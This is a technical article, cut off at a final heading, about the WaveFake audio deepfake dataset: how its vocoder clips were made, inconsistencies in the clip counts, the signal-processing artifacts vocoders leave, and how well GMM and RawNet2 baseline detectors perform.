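# WaveFake: a dataset of synthetic speech for audio deepfake detection

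## What WaveFake contains and how its clips were made

WaveFake is a public dataset of about 118,000 clips of machine-generated speech in English and Japanese, totaling about 196 hours. Joel Frank and Lea Schönherr of Ruhr University Bochum, in Germany, released it in 2021 to help researchers build software that detects fake speech. Most of the clips are based on recordings of real people reading aloud. Frank and Schönherr reduced each recording to a spectrogram, an image of its frequencies over time, and used a neural network to rebuild the audio from it. The rebuilt clips keep the original words, voice and timing but contain small artifacts from the network.

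Frank worked on systems security and Schönherr on signal processing, both at the university's Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security. The German Research Foundation funded the project through CASA (Cybersecurity in the Age of Large-Scale Adversaries), a research cluster in Bochum, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's December 2021 news article *Identifying fake voice recordings*. The accompanying paper, Frank and Schönherr's *WaveFake* (2021), opens with a fraud in which criminals obtained $243,000 by imitating an executive's voice with synthetic speech. The paper also gives a scientific reason for the dataset. Research on detecting deepfakes, media that a neural network has generated or altered to pass as real, had concentrated on images, and Frank and Schönherr thought it had neglected audio.

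WaveFake was not the first large collection of fake speech, although Schönherr told Ruhr-Universität Bochum that "such a dataset for audio deepfakes did not exist before." ASVspoof, a recurring research challenge on detecting fake speech, had published one two years earlier. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) describes 17 systems for text-to-speech and voice conversion (which makes one speaker sound like another), built on a corpus of 107 speakers. The dataset's three partitions hold 108,978 fake clips in total, nearly as many as WaveFake. ASVspoof grew out of the protection of voice-based identity checks, so it arguably served another purpose. But Todisco, Wang and colleagues (2019) wrote in a separate paper, also called *ASVspoof 2019*, that the challenge also "embraces the growing importance of fake audio detection", and some of its systems already produced sound with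 neural networks.

A second collection, Fake or Real, also dates from 2019. Its makers, at the APTLY lab at York University in Canada, say on the lab's *Datasets* page that it has more than 195,000 real and synthetic utterances, and that the synthesisers include Deep Voice 3 and Google's WaveNet. *The Tug-of-War Between Deepfake Generation and Detection* (2024) puts the number of synthetic utterances at about 87,000, and *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning* (2026) reports that they cover 33 artificial voices. Frank and Schönherr do not cite Fake or Real.

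Unlike Fake or Real and ASVspoof 2019, WaveFake has matched copies on a large scale. In Fake or Real, the synthetic voices never occur among the real ones, so a classifier could learn to recognise those particular voices and nothing about synthesis, as *Open Challenges in Synthetic Speech Detection* (2022) points out. The text-to-speech systems in ASVspoof 2019 read out sentences drawn at random from a text corpus. In WaveFake, most fake clips are copies of a real recording. Each English recording has seven fake versions, each made by a different network, so any differences among the eight clips come from the synthesis process.

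### From text to sound, and from sound back to sound

Text-to-speech (TTS) software usually works in two stages. First, a network uses the text to predict a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the speech should have at each moment and frequency. A second component, the vocoder, then turns the spectrogram into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play. The model page for SpeechBrain's *Vocoder with HiFIGAN trained on LJSpeech* describes the same two stages.

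A program computes a spectrogram from a recording by cutting the waveform into short overlapping windows and applying a Fourier transform to each. The transform splits the window into pure tones and gives the strength and phase of each, where phase is the tone's position in its cycle. The spectrogram shows the strengths but omits the phases.

Speech synthesisers mostly use a mel spectrogram, which spaces the frequencies roughly as human hearing separates them. A common formula converts a frequency f in hertz to mels:

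m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f / 700)

The range from 1,000 to 2,000 Hz spans about 521 mels, while the equally wide range from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz spans only about 138. A mel spectrogram therefore represents low frequencies in finer detail than high ones.

Resynthesis generates a clip from an existing recording, without using the text. This example uses the settings listed for *thorsten hifigan ft ljspeech*, a vocoder built with the same open-source toolkit that Frank and Schönherr used. Other vocoders differ a little. At 22,050 samples a second, a six-second clip from LJSpeech, the English corpus behind most of WaveFake, contains 132,300 samples. The program measures the frequencies in a window of 1,024 samples, about 46 milliseconds, then moves on by 256 samples and repeats, which yields about 517 windows. It merges the frequencies of each window into 80 mel bands between 80 and 7,600 Hz. The resulting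 80 by 517 grid holds about 41,000 numbers, less than a third as many as the recording. From this grid, the vocoder generates 256 new samples for every column, producing six seconds of the same woman reading the same sentence.

The grid holds no phases and only coarse detail at the top of its range. With these settings it holds nothing above 7,600 Hz, although a file at this sampling rate can carry sound up to 11,025 Hz. The vocoder has to fill in the missing information from what it learned in training, and this step produces the measurable differences between WaveFake and real speech, many of which are in the high frequencies.

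*Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025), which made its own training data by copying real recordings with vocoders, gives the usual justification for this method. The paper assumes that a vocoder copy is equivalent to the output of an ideal text-to-speech engine or voice converter. A flawless first stage would predict exactly the spectrogram that a real speaker produces, so the vocoder can start from a real speaker's spectrogram instead. This makes for a clean experiment, but actual first stages get rhythm, stress and pronunciation slightly wrong, and resynthesised clips give a detector no examples of those errors to train on. Whether such clips should be called deepfakes at all was later disputed.

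### Two readers and six architectures

Each source corpus has a single female speaker. LJSpeech contains 24 hours of passages from seven non-fiction books, split into 13,100 clips of about six seconds each. The reader recorded them on the built-in microphone of a MacBook Pro. Frank and Schönherr also used part of JSUT, a Japanese corpus. This part, basic5000, has 5,000 sentences that cover all the basic kanji, read by a native speaker in an anechoic (echo-free) room. The clips average 4.8 seconds and total 6.7 hours. These details come from the *WaveFake* record (2021) on Zenodo, which hosts the files.

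According to the record, Frank and Schönherr used vocoders that other people had already trained on LJSpeech or JSUT. They took WaveGlow from its official release and the other networks from a popular implementation on GitHub. Each vocoder therefore reproduced a voice it had been trained on, and most of the recordings it reproduced were in its training data. The copies are probably better than the same networks would make of a new voice.

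Five of the six architectures are generative adversarial networks (GANs) (*AI-Synthesized Voice Detection Using Neural Vocoder Artifacts*, 2023). In a GAN, a generator network produces audio, and discriminator networks learn to distinguish that audio from recordings. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminators perform poorly. The five GANs differ mainly in the other comparisons used in training.

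**MelGAN** upsamples the spectrogram through convolutional layers until there is one value for each audio sample. Three discriminators evaluate the result, one at the full sampling rate and two at lower rates. Training also uses feature matching, which pushes the discriminators' internal responses to the fake clip towards their responses to the real one. The original design does not compare the two clips' spectrograms directly. WaveFake also includes a set from a larger version, MelGAN Large, so researchers can study the effect of model size within one family.

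**Parallel WaveGAN** turns random noise into speech, guided by the mel spectrogram. It is trained to produce output that its discriminator classifies as real and that matches the recording's ordinary spectrogram at several window lengths. Short windows show timing more precisely and long ones show pitch more precisely, so a network trained to match only one length could neglect either timing or pitch.

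**Full-band MelGAN** keeps MelGAN's general design but gives the generator more context and replaces feature matching with the kind of spectrogram comparison that Parallel WaveGAN uses. **Multi-band MelGAN**, from the same paper, changes the design further to make it faster. Its generator produces several frequency bands in parallel, and a fixed filter joins them into one waveform. Training compares spectrograms for the whole signal and for each band.

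**HiFi-GAN** is designed to model the waves of many different periods that make up speech. *HiFi-GAN*, the paper that introduced it, argues that modelling these periodic patterns is crucial to quality. One group of the model's discriminators processes every second sample, every third, every fifth and so on, while another processes the signal at several scales. Training also compares mel spectrograms and uses feature matching.

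**WaveGlow** is the exception, a flow-based model with no discriminator. It uses a chain of reversible steps to turn a recording, given its mel spectrogram, into something like random noise. It is trained to maximize the probability it assigns to real recordings. To produce speech, it starts with new random noise and runs the steps in reverse.

One of the ten sets, about 14 percent of the dataset, begins with text. Frank and Schönherr took sentences from Common Voice, Mozilla's crowd-sourced speech collection, to avoid overlap with the training material. A conformer, a network that combines convolutions for local patterns with attention for longer-range ones, predicted a mel spectrogram for each sentence, and a Parallel WaveGAN converted the spectrogram into audio. These clips have no matching real recordings because nobody in the source corpora read those sentences.

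*A Survey on Speech Deepfake Detection* (2024) wrongly lists "six different GAN-based TTS algorithms" for WaveFake. WaveGlow is not a GAN, and nine of the ten sets were made without text-to-speech.

### How many clips there are

The paper gives a total of 117,985 clips, but the seven LJSpeech sets, two JSUT sets and reported 16,283 text-to-speech phrases add up to 117,983. The number of phrases is probably an error for 16,285, which would make the sum exact. The Zenodo record gives 16,283 in one paragraph and "16.285", with a German thousands separator, in another.

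| What the vocoder received | Vocoders | Sets | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrograms of LJSpeech recordings | MelGAN, MelGAN Large, Multi-band MelGAN, Full-band MelGAN, Parallel WaveGAN, HiFi-GAN, WaveGlow | 7 | 91,700 |
| Spectrograms of JSUT recordings | Multi-band MelGAN, Parallel WaveGAN | 2 | 10,000 |
| Spectrograms predicted from Common Voice sentences | Parallel WaveGAN | 1 | 16,285 |
| Total | | 10 | 117,985 |

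Zenodo lists a different total, 104,885 clips and 175 hours. That is 13,100 fewer clips, exactly the size of one LJSpeech set. The difference appears to be a set added later. In the conference proceedings abstract, Frank and Schönherr count nine sample sets from five architectures, but the version on the *WaveFake* code page has ten sets from six. The added architecture was almost certainly HiFi-GAN, the only one of the six missing from the Zenodo description.

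The version history is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. The *WaveFake* download grew from 23.4 GB in version 1.1.0 to 28.9 GB in version 1.2.0, the current one, while the description stayed the same. Twenty-four hours of 16-bit audio at 22,050 samples a second take up about 3.8 GB before compression. The extra 5.5 GB is therefore more than a HiFi-GAN set would need, so something else must have changed too, perhaps the way the authors packed the archive. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection in Vocoder Recognition via Latent Feature Reconstruction* (2024), which used the dataset, provides better evidence because it lists seven LJSpeech sets of 13,100 clips each, including HiFi-GAN.

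Some later papers still use the older figures. *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024) gives 104,885 fakes. *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 39 collections, lists 122,985 utterances for WaveFake, which is 104,885 plus the 18,100 real recordings in the two source corpora. *AUDETER* (2025) lists about 137,000 clips, close to the newer count plus the real recordings, but gives the older duration of 175 hours.

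*SpecRNet* (2022), a detector paper, is the most confusing case. It reports 104,885 fake and 13,100 real clips, which also add up to 117,985, but only because the real LJSpeech set is as large as one fake set. It names HiFi-GAN among its generators and still gives the lower count of fakes. Anyone comparing results across papers has to find out whether each experiment included the HiFi-GAN clips, because the total alone doesn't show this.

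A separate Zenodo record from January 2024, *WaveFake-Extension*, contains another 39,300 clips from two newer vocoders, BigVGAN and Avocodo. The totals above do not include them.

### Download, licence and the case for openness

The WaveFake download contains no real speech. Users download LJSpeech and JSUT separately and point the WaveFake scripts to one folder of real clips and one of fake ones. This is why some survey tables list WaveFake with zero real samples, although training an ordinary detector on it requires adding some.

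Frank and Schönherr released WaveFake under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA 4.0, which allows anyone to copy and adapt the clips, even commercially, on condition that they credit the source and publish any adaptations under the same licence. Staněk and colleagues warn that this condition may extend to resources derived from such a dataset, which could be a serious obstacle for companies.

Frank and Schönherr raise the legal question of whether a recording's licence carries over to a resynthesised copy, but leave it open in an appendix. The copy contains none of the original file's samples, yet a listener hears the same person reading the same sentence at the same pace. The question matters little for LJSpeech, which is in the public domain, and more for JSUT, whose makers set terms of use.

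Frank and Schönherr are firmer about the ethics of publishing. They support publishing detection research even though forgers may read it and adapt, because they hold the old computer security position that a defence which depends on secrecy does not last. Attackers will eventually adjust to any detector, and withholding the work mostly hurts the people trying to build the next one. WaveFake's release also gave forgers little that they lacked, since the vocoders and their trained weights were already free to download.

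## How vocoder output differs from a real recording

A vocoder trace is a regular error that a vocoder leaves in the sound it generates. It is usually too faint to hear, and it recurs across clips, whatever the words. Developers have more reason to fix audible flaws, such as a flat tone of voice. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) separate perceptible from imperceptible "fingerprints" for this reason in *Perceptible or Not?*. They expect audible features to change as generators improve, while inaudible errors may persist.

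Microphones and rooms also leave traces in a recording. If a detector were trained only on real speech from LJSpeech, which was recorded on a laptop, and fakes based on JSUT's echo-free recordings, it could learn to recognise the laptop's sound instead of signs of synthesis. Matched copies reduce this risk because the spectrogram carries over much of the background noise and the microphone's effect on the sound.

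### Measurements on LJSpeech and its copies

In *WaveFake*, Frank and Schönherr first compared spectrograms of a single clip, LJ008-0217. Every architecture's version differed visibly from the original, though the differences were generally inaudible. They pointed to errors in the pauses, where the recording contains almost no energy, and at high frequencies, especially in the voice. MelGAN and WaveGlow also produced horizontal lines that repeat up the spectrogram, each one a tone that stays at the same frequency while the speech changes. The other networks, which all compare spectrograms during training, did not.

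The next analysis covered 10,000 LJSpeech clips and their copies, which makes it stronger evidence than one clip judged by eye. For each clip, Frank and Schönherr estimated the pitch, searching between 50 and 500 Hz, and the spectral centroid, which is the average frequency weighted by strength.

| Version | Average pitch (Hz) | Standard deviation of pitch (Hz) | Spectral centroid (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
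| LJSpeech original | 137.6 | 49.6 | 2,367.8 |
| MelGAN | 133.5 | 47.0 | 2,414.8 |
| MelGAN Large | 130.9 | 46.2 | 2,355.6 |
| Full-band MelGAN | 135.2 | 48.9 | 2,362.2 |
| Multi-band MelGAN | 133.5 | 48.2 | 2,414.8 |
| HiFi-GAN | 133.6 | 48.1 | 2,374.5 |
| WaveGlow | 135.8 | 47.4 | 2,422.6 |
| Parallel WaveGAN | 131.0 | 47.1 | 2,348.3 |

All seven copies have a lower and less varied pitch than the original. The differences are small, and even MelGAN Large is less than a semitone too low. The absolute values look odd, since women's voices typically average around 200 Hz. The pitch tracker may also have assigned values to pauses and unvoiced consonants. If so, part of the difference could come from how vocoders fill silence rather than how they reproduce the voice.

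Four copies have a higher spectral centroid than the original, and three have a lower one. MelGAN and Multi-band MelGAN have the same centroid to two decimal places and nearly the same pitch, which may be a copying error in the paper's table.

The third analysis measured the average energy in each narrow frequency band. The curves for the copies have the same overall shape as the curve for LJSpeech but differ most clearly at high frequencies. Frank and Schönherr plotted the difference relative to the original energy. Speech has little energy at these frequencies, so a tiny absolute error can look large on the plot and still be inaudible.

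### Why upsampling leaves regular marks

For each second of audio, a vocoder has to turn about 86 spectrogram columns into 22,050 samples. MelGAN does this in four layers, which multiply the rate by 8, 8, 2 and 2. Each layer is a transposed convolution, which inserts zeros between the incoming values and slides a learned filter over the result. Pons, Pascual and colleagues (2020) showed in *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* how this operation creates steady tones.

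The effect is easiest to see with a constant input μ. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening*, write the output as

y[sm + r] = μ · G_r

Here s is the factor by which the layer raises the rate, m indexes the groups of s output samples, and r is a sample's position within its group. G_r is the sum of the filter weights that fall on that position. If a layer doubles the rate and its filter has the weights 1, 1, 1, two of the weights fall on every even position and one on every odd position. A constant input of 1 then comes out as 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on, which contains a tone that the input did not have.

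A filter whose length is a multiple of s avoids this uneven overlap, and all of MelGAN's filters meet that condition. But the weights within each filter are not equal, so the sums can still differ. When Pons and colleagues fed white noise to an untrained MelGAN with random weights, the horizontal lines were already there.

The possible frequencies depend on the network's layout, because they are multiples of the rate at which values enter a layer. Liu and Liu work this out for OpenVoice, a voice-cloning system that also runs at 22,050 Hz and uses the same four factors as MelGAN. Its third layer receives 22,050 / (2 × 2) = 5,512.5 values a second, so a tone can appear at 5,512.5 Hz. The same arithmetic applies to MelGAN. Liu and Liu also checked their method on 200 recordings from the newer generator CosyVoice2 and found narrow peaks near 6 and 10 kHz, as they had calculated.

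*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) attributes this pattern to the architecture rather than to training data or learned weights. The architecture does determine where peaks can occur, but Liu and Liu point out that their strength depends on the learned filters and later processing. Some predicted peaks may therefore be too weak to measure.

*Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors besides tones. Upsampling copies a mirror image of the low frequencies into the empty upper range. The network's nonlinear functions also create overtones above half the sampling rate, the highest frequency the file can represent, and these fold back to lower frequencies as false components.

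Training can suppress much of this. Pons and colleagues trained music-separation networks with different upsampling layers, and those with transposed convolutions scored among the best. Informal listening still revealed tones, especially in silent passages and on unfamiliar material. This is consistent with the errors Frank and Schönherr saw in pauses, although the networks Pons and colleagues trained were not vocoders.

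Training may also explain why only MelGAN and WaveGlow showed repeating lines, since neither directly compares spectrograms during training and a faint steady tone adds little to their loss. MelGAN Large and Full-band MelGAN, both in WaveFake, are a good pair for testing this idea because their generators are similar but only Full-band MelGAN trains with a spectrogram comparison.

Frank and Schönherr had already found such marks in images. In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020), they and four colleagues averaged the frequency spectra of 10,000 pictures from each of several GANs and found grid-like patterns that real photographs lack. They then trained three versions of one generator, StyleGAN, with different upsampling methods, and the smoother methods left weaker patterns. This is firmer evidence of cause than the comparisons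 in WaveFake, where the vocoders differ in many ways at once.

Later vocoders may leave fewer artifacts. Gu and colleagues built one that replaces transposed convolutions with conventional resampling and filtering. It matched existing systems on speech and beat them on singing and music. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, expect spectral errors to shrink further and recommend giving phonetics and prosody more weight in detection. The peaks in CosyVoice2 suggest that spectral errors have not disappeared yet.

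### How LFCC and MFCC summarise a spectrum

Many detectors work on a compact summary of the spectrum, not on the waveform itself. Two common summaries are linear frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCC) and mel frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCC). The procedure is the same for both except in the second step:

1. Compute a spectrogram, for example from 20-millisecond frames. This gives a magnitude |X(t,k)| for each frame t and frequency k.
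2. Combine neighbouring frequencies with S triangular filters: E(t,s) = Σₖ |X(t,k)| · H(s,k), where H(s,k) is the weight that filter s gives to frequency k. LFCC spaces the filters evenly in hertz, MFCC evenly in mels.
3. Take the logarithm, which keeps loud bands from swamping quiet ones.
4. Apply a cosine transform across the filters: c(t,r) = Σₛ log E(t,s) · cos(π · r · (s + 0.5) / S). The coefficient for r = 0 gives the overall level, r = 1 contrasts low frequencies with high ones, and larger values of r describe finer ripples.
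5. Add the rate of change, or delta: d(t) = Σₙ n · [c(t+n) − c(t−n)] / (2 · Σₙ n²), with n running from 1 to a chosen N. Repeating the step on the deltas gives double deltas.

*WaveFake* uses 20 coefficients with their deltas and double deltas, so 60 numbers describe each frame.

On the mel scale, 1,000 Hz is 1,000 mels but 7,000 Hz is only about 2,702. WaveFake's detectors resample all audio to 16 kHz, which limits the frequency range to 8,000 Hz. If 20 filters cover that range, the mel filters used by MFCC are about 200 Hz apart near 1,000 Hz and about 920 Hz apart near 7,000 Hz, while the linear filters used by LFCC are 381 Hz apart everywhere. Only five of the mel filters have their centres above 4,000 Hz, compared with ten of the linear ones. MFCC therefore averages a narrow peak near the top of the range with a much wider stretch of ordinary sound. Frank and Schönherr suspected that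 this was why their LFCC detectors outperformed the MFCC ones.

### Which frequencies the detectors used

To examine this, Frank and Schönherr applied BlurIG, an attribution method that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a classifier's output. It starts from a heavily blurred input and adds up the effect on the output as detail returns. They ran it on the clip from the spectrogram comparison with four LFCC classifiers, each trained with fake clips from a different vocoder.

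The classifiers for MelGAN Large and Full-band MelGAN relied mostly on high frequencies, while those for Multi-band MelGAN and Parallel WaveGAN also used low ones. The MelGAN Large classifier spread its weight over many features, while the Parallel WaveGAN one concentrated on a few filters. Frank and Schönherr concluded that detectors need high frequencies but cannot neglect low ones. Because this result comes from one clip and four classifiers, it is better treated as an illustration than as a general finding.

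*What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026) tests newer detectors more directly by muting one frequency band at a time. It reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags real speech. In one test, muting 7.2 to 8 kHz raised the rate from 9.50 to 26.15 percent for a detector built on XLS-R, a large pretrained speech network. In another, muting that band had little effect, while muting everything below 0.8 kHz had the largest, raising the rate from 21.21 to 32.53 percent. The useful frequencies evidently vary with the test material. Some of the increase may also come from the muting itself, because a recording with a missing band is unlike anything the detector was trained on.

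### Identifying a vocoder from its trace

If each vocoder leaves its own trace, a classifier should be able to identify the vocoder as well as detect the fake. *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Vocoder Fingerprints of Fake Audio* (Yan, Yi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with eight vocoders and Mandarin speech, using different speakers for training and testing. The best system, a neural network with LFCC input, reached an F1 score (which combines precision with the share of cases found) of 99.99 percent. Averaged over four networks, LFCC scored 97.51 percent and MFCC 93.96 percent, so the features with more high-frequency detail again did better.

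That experiment left open whether the classifier had recognised an architecture or one trained copy of it. In *Distinguishing Neural Speech Synthesis Models Through Fingerprints in Speech Waveforms*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2023) trained several copies of each of four architectures, changing the random starting point or the batch size. A classifier identified the architecture with an F1 score of 98.44 percent when the test clips came from the copies it had trained on, and 91.20 percent when they came from new copies. It could also distinguish four Parallel WaveGANs that differed only in their random starting point, with a score of 95.73 percent. These results suggest that individual training runs leave detectable traces in the audio, though weaker ones than the architecture does.

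Zhang and colleagues also tested complete text-to-speech systems. Their classifier still recognised the vocoder, with a score of 98.42 percent, after they changed the network that predicts the spectrogram. When they changed the vocoder instead, the score for recognising that network fell to 10.05 percent, because the vocoder's trace masked the network's. The vocoder's trace survives when the spectrogram comes from text, which supports using resynthesised clips to study vocoders.

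Researchers at Bochum and elsewhere have since used WaveFake for source tracing. In *Lightweight Detection and Model Attribution of Synthetic Speech via Residual Statistical Fingerprints*, Pizarro, Laszkiewicz and colleagues (2024) combined WaveFake's copies of LJSpeech with clips from newer generators, covering ten models in all. They average each clip's spectrum over time and subtract the averaged spectrum of a filtered version of the same clip. The mean of these differences over many clips from one model is that model's fingerprint. They attribute a new clip to the model with the nearest fingerprint, using a distance that accounts for how frequencies normally vary and correlate.

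This simple method identified all ten models with an accuracy of 1.00. In a related test of whether a clip came from one particular model, about 80 examples were enough to build a reliable fingerprint. The conditions were favourable, with a single voice and a fixed list of candidates. Li and colleagues compared ten other generators, including versions of MelGAN and HiFi-GAN. Their best classifier's accuracy fell from 99.7 percent to 85.7 percent on a different corpus with new speakers and sentences. Audio changes that most listeners could not hear also reduced accuracy, sometimes sharply.

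Ordinary processing has a similar effect. MP3 compression cut the score of Pizarro and colleagues' method on the LJSpeech-based clips from 1.00 to 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and reverberation cut it to 0.65. The distortions evidently altered the traces without erasing them, because when Pizarro and colleagues recalculated the fingerprints from clips with the same kind of distortion, the scores recovered to 0.99 and 0.97.

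## What the baseline detectors recognise and where they fail

Frank and Schönherr published two baseline detectors with the dataset as a point of comparison for later research. Both came from the ASVspoof challenge. One is a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), an older statistical method that uses LFCC or MFCC features. The other is RawNet2, a neural network that takes the raw waveform as input. Frank and Schönherr tested both detectors on vocoders, sentences and a speaker absent from the training data, and on simulated phone audio.

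### The equal error rate

A detector gives each clip a score, and here a higher score means the clip is more likely to be real. The user picks a threshold and treats everything below it as fake. Suppose a detector scores 100 real clips and 100 fakes. With a high threshold it flags 20 real clips and misses 2 fakes, while with a low one it flags 3 real clips and misses 15 fakes. At a threshold in between, it flags 8 real clips and misses 8 fakes. Both error rates are then 8%, so its equal error rate (EER) is 0.08. An EER of 0 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the detector gets every clip wrong.

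Researchers can use the EER to compare detectors without agreeing on a threshold. They calculate it by using the correct labels for each test set to find the threshold at which the false positive and false negative rates are equal. A detector in use has one threshold, chosen in advance, so it may do worse on unfamiliar audio than its EER suggests.

Frank and Schönherr also give each detector's average EER. They describe it as covering all test sets, but the printed averages match the mean of only nine of the ten, leaving out the text-to-speech phrases.

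### How the two detectors work

A GMM describes data as a blend of bell curves. For one frame of audio, summarised by 60 LFCC or MFCC numbers x, it gives the probability density

p(x | θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · N(x; μᵢ, σᵢ²)

Each component i is a bell curve in 60 dimensions with its own centre μᵢ, spread σᵢ² and weight wᵢ, and θ stands for all of these values together. The detector needs two such models. One, θₙ, fits the real LJSpeech recordings, and the other, θₛ, fits the vocoder copies. The score of a new clip X is the difference between its log-likelihoods under the two:

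Λ(X) = log p(X | θₙ) − log p(X | θₛ)

If a clip has a log-likelihood of −4,000 under the model of real speech and −4,050 under the model of fake speech, its score is 50 and the real-speech model fits it better. A standard GMM ignores the order of the frames, so only the delta features carry information about change over time.

RawNet2 learns its features from raw audio instead of using hand-designed ones. It takes four seconds of audio (64,000 samples at 16 kHz), and Frank and Schönherr trimmed or padded every clip to that length. Convolutional layers pick out local patterns, and a gated recurrent unit, which processes a sequence step by step, condenses them into one vector. A final layer turns the vector into a decision. The configuration comes from *End-to-End Anti-Spoofing with RawNet2*, in which Tak, Patino and colleagues were the first to apply the network to fake speech. They thought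 it might learn cues that traditional detectors miss.

Frank and Schönherr trained both detectors for ten epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 128 clips. The GMMs had 128 components, or 256 when trained on several vocoders. Frank and Schönherr fitted them by gradient descent, although the *WaveFake* code page also offers expectation-maximisation, the classic method. The defaults on that page are five epochs, batches of eight and MFCC features, so running the script unchanged will not reproduce the published set-up.

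Frank and Schönherr held out 20 percent of the data for testing, or 2,620 clips for an LJSpeech set. An EER of 0.001 corresponds to misjudging about three real clips and three fake ones.

They also removed long silences before training. The appendix gives the limit as two seconds, but *Attack Agnostic Dataset* (Kawa, Plata and Syga, 2022), which built on the WaveFake code, describes the same procedure with a limit of 0.2 seconds. The difference matters because vocoders make visible errors in pauses. A two-second limit would leave in nearly all the pauses in a six-second clip, while a 0.2-second limit would remove many of them.

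### Training on a single vocoder

In the first test, seven versions of each detector were trained, each on real LJSpeech clips and a different vocoder's copies of them.

| Detector | Best average EER | Worst average EER | Mean of the seven averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMM with LFCC | 0.062 | 0.222 | 0.129 |
| GMM with MFCC | 0.214 | 0.360 | 0.295 |
| RawNet2 | 0.258 | 0.363 | 0.320 |

Some of the detailed results behind these averages look mislabelled. RawNet2 trained on WaveGlow has an EER of 0.316 on WaveGlow and 0.001 on Parallel WaveGAN, as if it had been trained on Parallel WaveGAN. The GMM tables show the same pattern, and Multi-band and Full-band MelGAN also appear to be swapped. This is probably because the tables list the vocoders in a different order in the rows and the columns. If the columns actually follow the row order, every detector does well on the vocoder it was trained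 on.

The text-to-speech phrases support this reading. Their audio was generated by a Parallel WaveGAN, and the RawNet2 labelled as trained on Parallel WaveGAN has an EER of 0.001 on them, against 0.250 for the one labelled WaveGlow. The row labels therefore seem right and the column headings wrong. This error would not affect averages across test sets or the results for MelGAN, MelGAN Large and HiFi-GAN, whose columns have the same position in both orders. Frank and Schönherr's remarks on the resemblance between Parallel WaveGAN and WaveGlow are less reliable, since they are based partly on the doubtful columns.

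RawNet2 trained on MelGAN has an EER of 0.001 on both MelGAN and its larger version. On the other five English sets, its EER is between 0.407 and 0.525, which is close to guessing. A GMM trained on LFCC features from the same clips has an EER between 0.094 and 0.189 across all seven English sets. RawNet2 evidently learned something very specific to the MelGAN generator, while the GMM learned a more general pattern that other vocoders partly share.

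The best single training set for the GMM was Full-band MelGAN. Frank and Schönherr find this intuitive, because that network has something in common with both MelGAN Large and Parallel WaveGAN.

WaveFake reports that LFCC "strictly" outperformed MFCC and therefore uses only LFCC in the later GMM tests. LFCC did better on average with every training set, but not in every individual result. On the two Japanese sets, the GMM trained on MelGAN did better with MFCC, scoring 0.077 and 0.074 against 0.384 and 0.533 with LFCC. The GMM trained on MelGAN Large shows a similar reversal. High-frequency detail may have hurt LFCC here, perhaps because it also carries the sound of the microphone and the room.

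### Leaving one vocoder out

A forger may use a vocoder that a detector's makers have never seen. To simulate this, Frank and Schönherr trained each detector on six of the vocoders and tested it on all of them, including the one left out. The best average EER was 0.058 for the GMM, barely below its earlier 0.062, and 0.040 for RawNet2, down from 0.258. Variety in the training data therefore helped RawNet2 far more than the GMM.

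RawNet2 had an EER of 0.196 on HiFi-GAN clips when it had not trained on them, and between 0.046 and 0.098 when it had. Leaving HiFi-GAN out of training made almost no difference for the GMM, whose EER on those clips was 0.047 without it and between 0.039 and 0.053 with it. The GMM had difficulty with MelGAN in either case, with an EER of 0.220 without MelGAN in training and between 0.176 and 0.231 with it.

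The best RawNet2 model did worse on one of the vocoders in its own training data than its average suggests. Its EER there was 0.137, and Frank and Schönherr call an error rate of that size unacceptable in real life.

### New sentences and a new speaker

The text-to-speech phrases keep the LJSpeech voice but have new wording and a predicted spectrogram. They were among the easiest fakes to detect. The GMMs trained on six vocoders scored between 0.002 and 0.009 on them, and the corresponding RawNet2 models between 0.005 and 0.089. Frank and Schönherr had expected copies of training recordings to be the highest-quality fakes and so the hardest to detect, and this result is consistent with that. (The paper uses "undermines" here, probably a slip for "underlines".) However, these phrases have no matching recordings, so differences in the sentences may also have helped the detectors.

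JSUT, the Japanese corpus, is a much harder change, since the speaker, the language and the room are all new. Here are the results on the two sets of JSUT copies for the detectors trained on six vocoders:

| Vocoder left out of training | GMM, Multi-band MelGAN copies | GMM, Parallel WaveGAN copies | RawNet2, Multi-band MelGAN copies | RawNet2, Parallel WaveGAN copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MelGAN | 0.023 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
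| MelGAN Large | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| Multi-band MelGAN | 0.058 | 0.141 | 0.860 | 0.758 |
| Full-band MelGAN | 0.084 | 0.220 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| HiFi-GAN | 0.020 | 0.061 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Parallel WaveGAN | 0.033 | 0.101 | 0.047 | 0.123 |
| WaveGlow | 0.031 | 0.078 | 0.828 | 0.904 |

The GMM generalises fairly well. Even when trained on a single vocoder, five of the seven LFCC versions had equal error rates of 0.123 or lower on both Japanese sets, which suggests that part of the trace a vocoder leaves is the same for a new voice and language. Full-band MelGAN seems to be the most important vocoder to train on, because the GMM did worst when it was left out of training.

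RawNet2 performs either very well or very badly. Its most extreme result comes from the first test, where the version trained on Parallel WaveGAN alone had an equal error rate of 0.999 on the Parallel WaveGAN copies of JSUT. The same version made almost no errors on the Parallel WaveGAN copies of LJSpeech, under either reading of the column headings.

### What an error rate near 1 means

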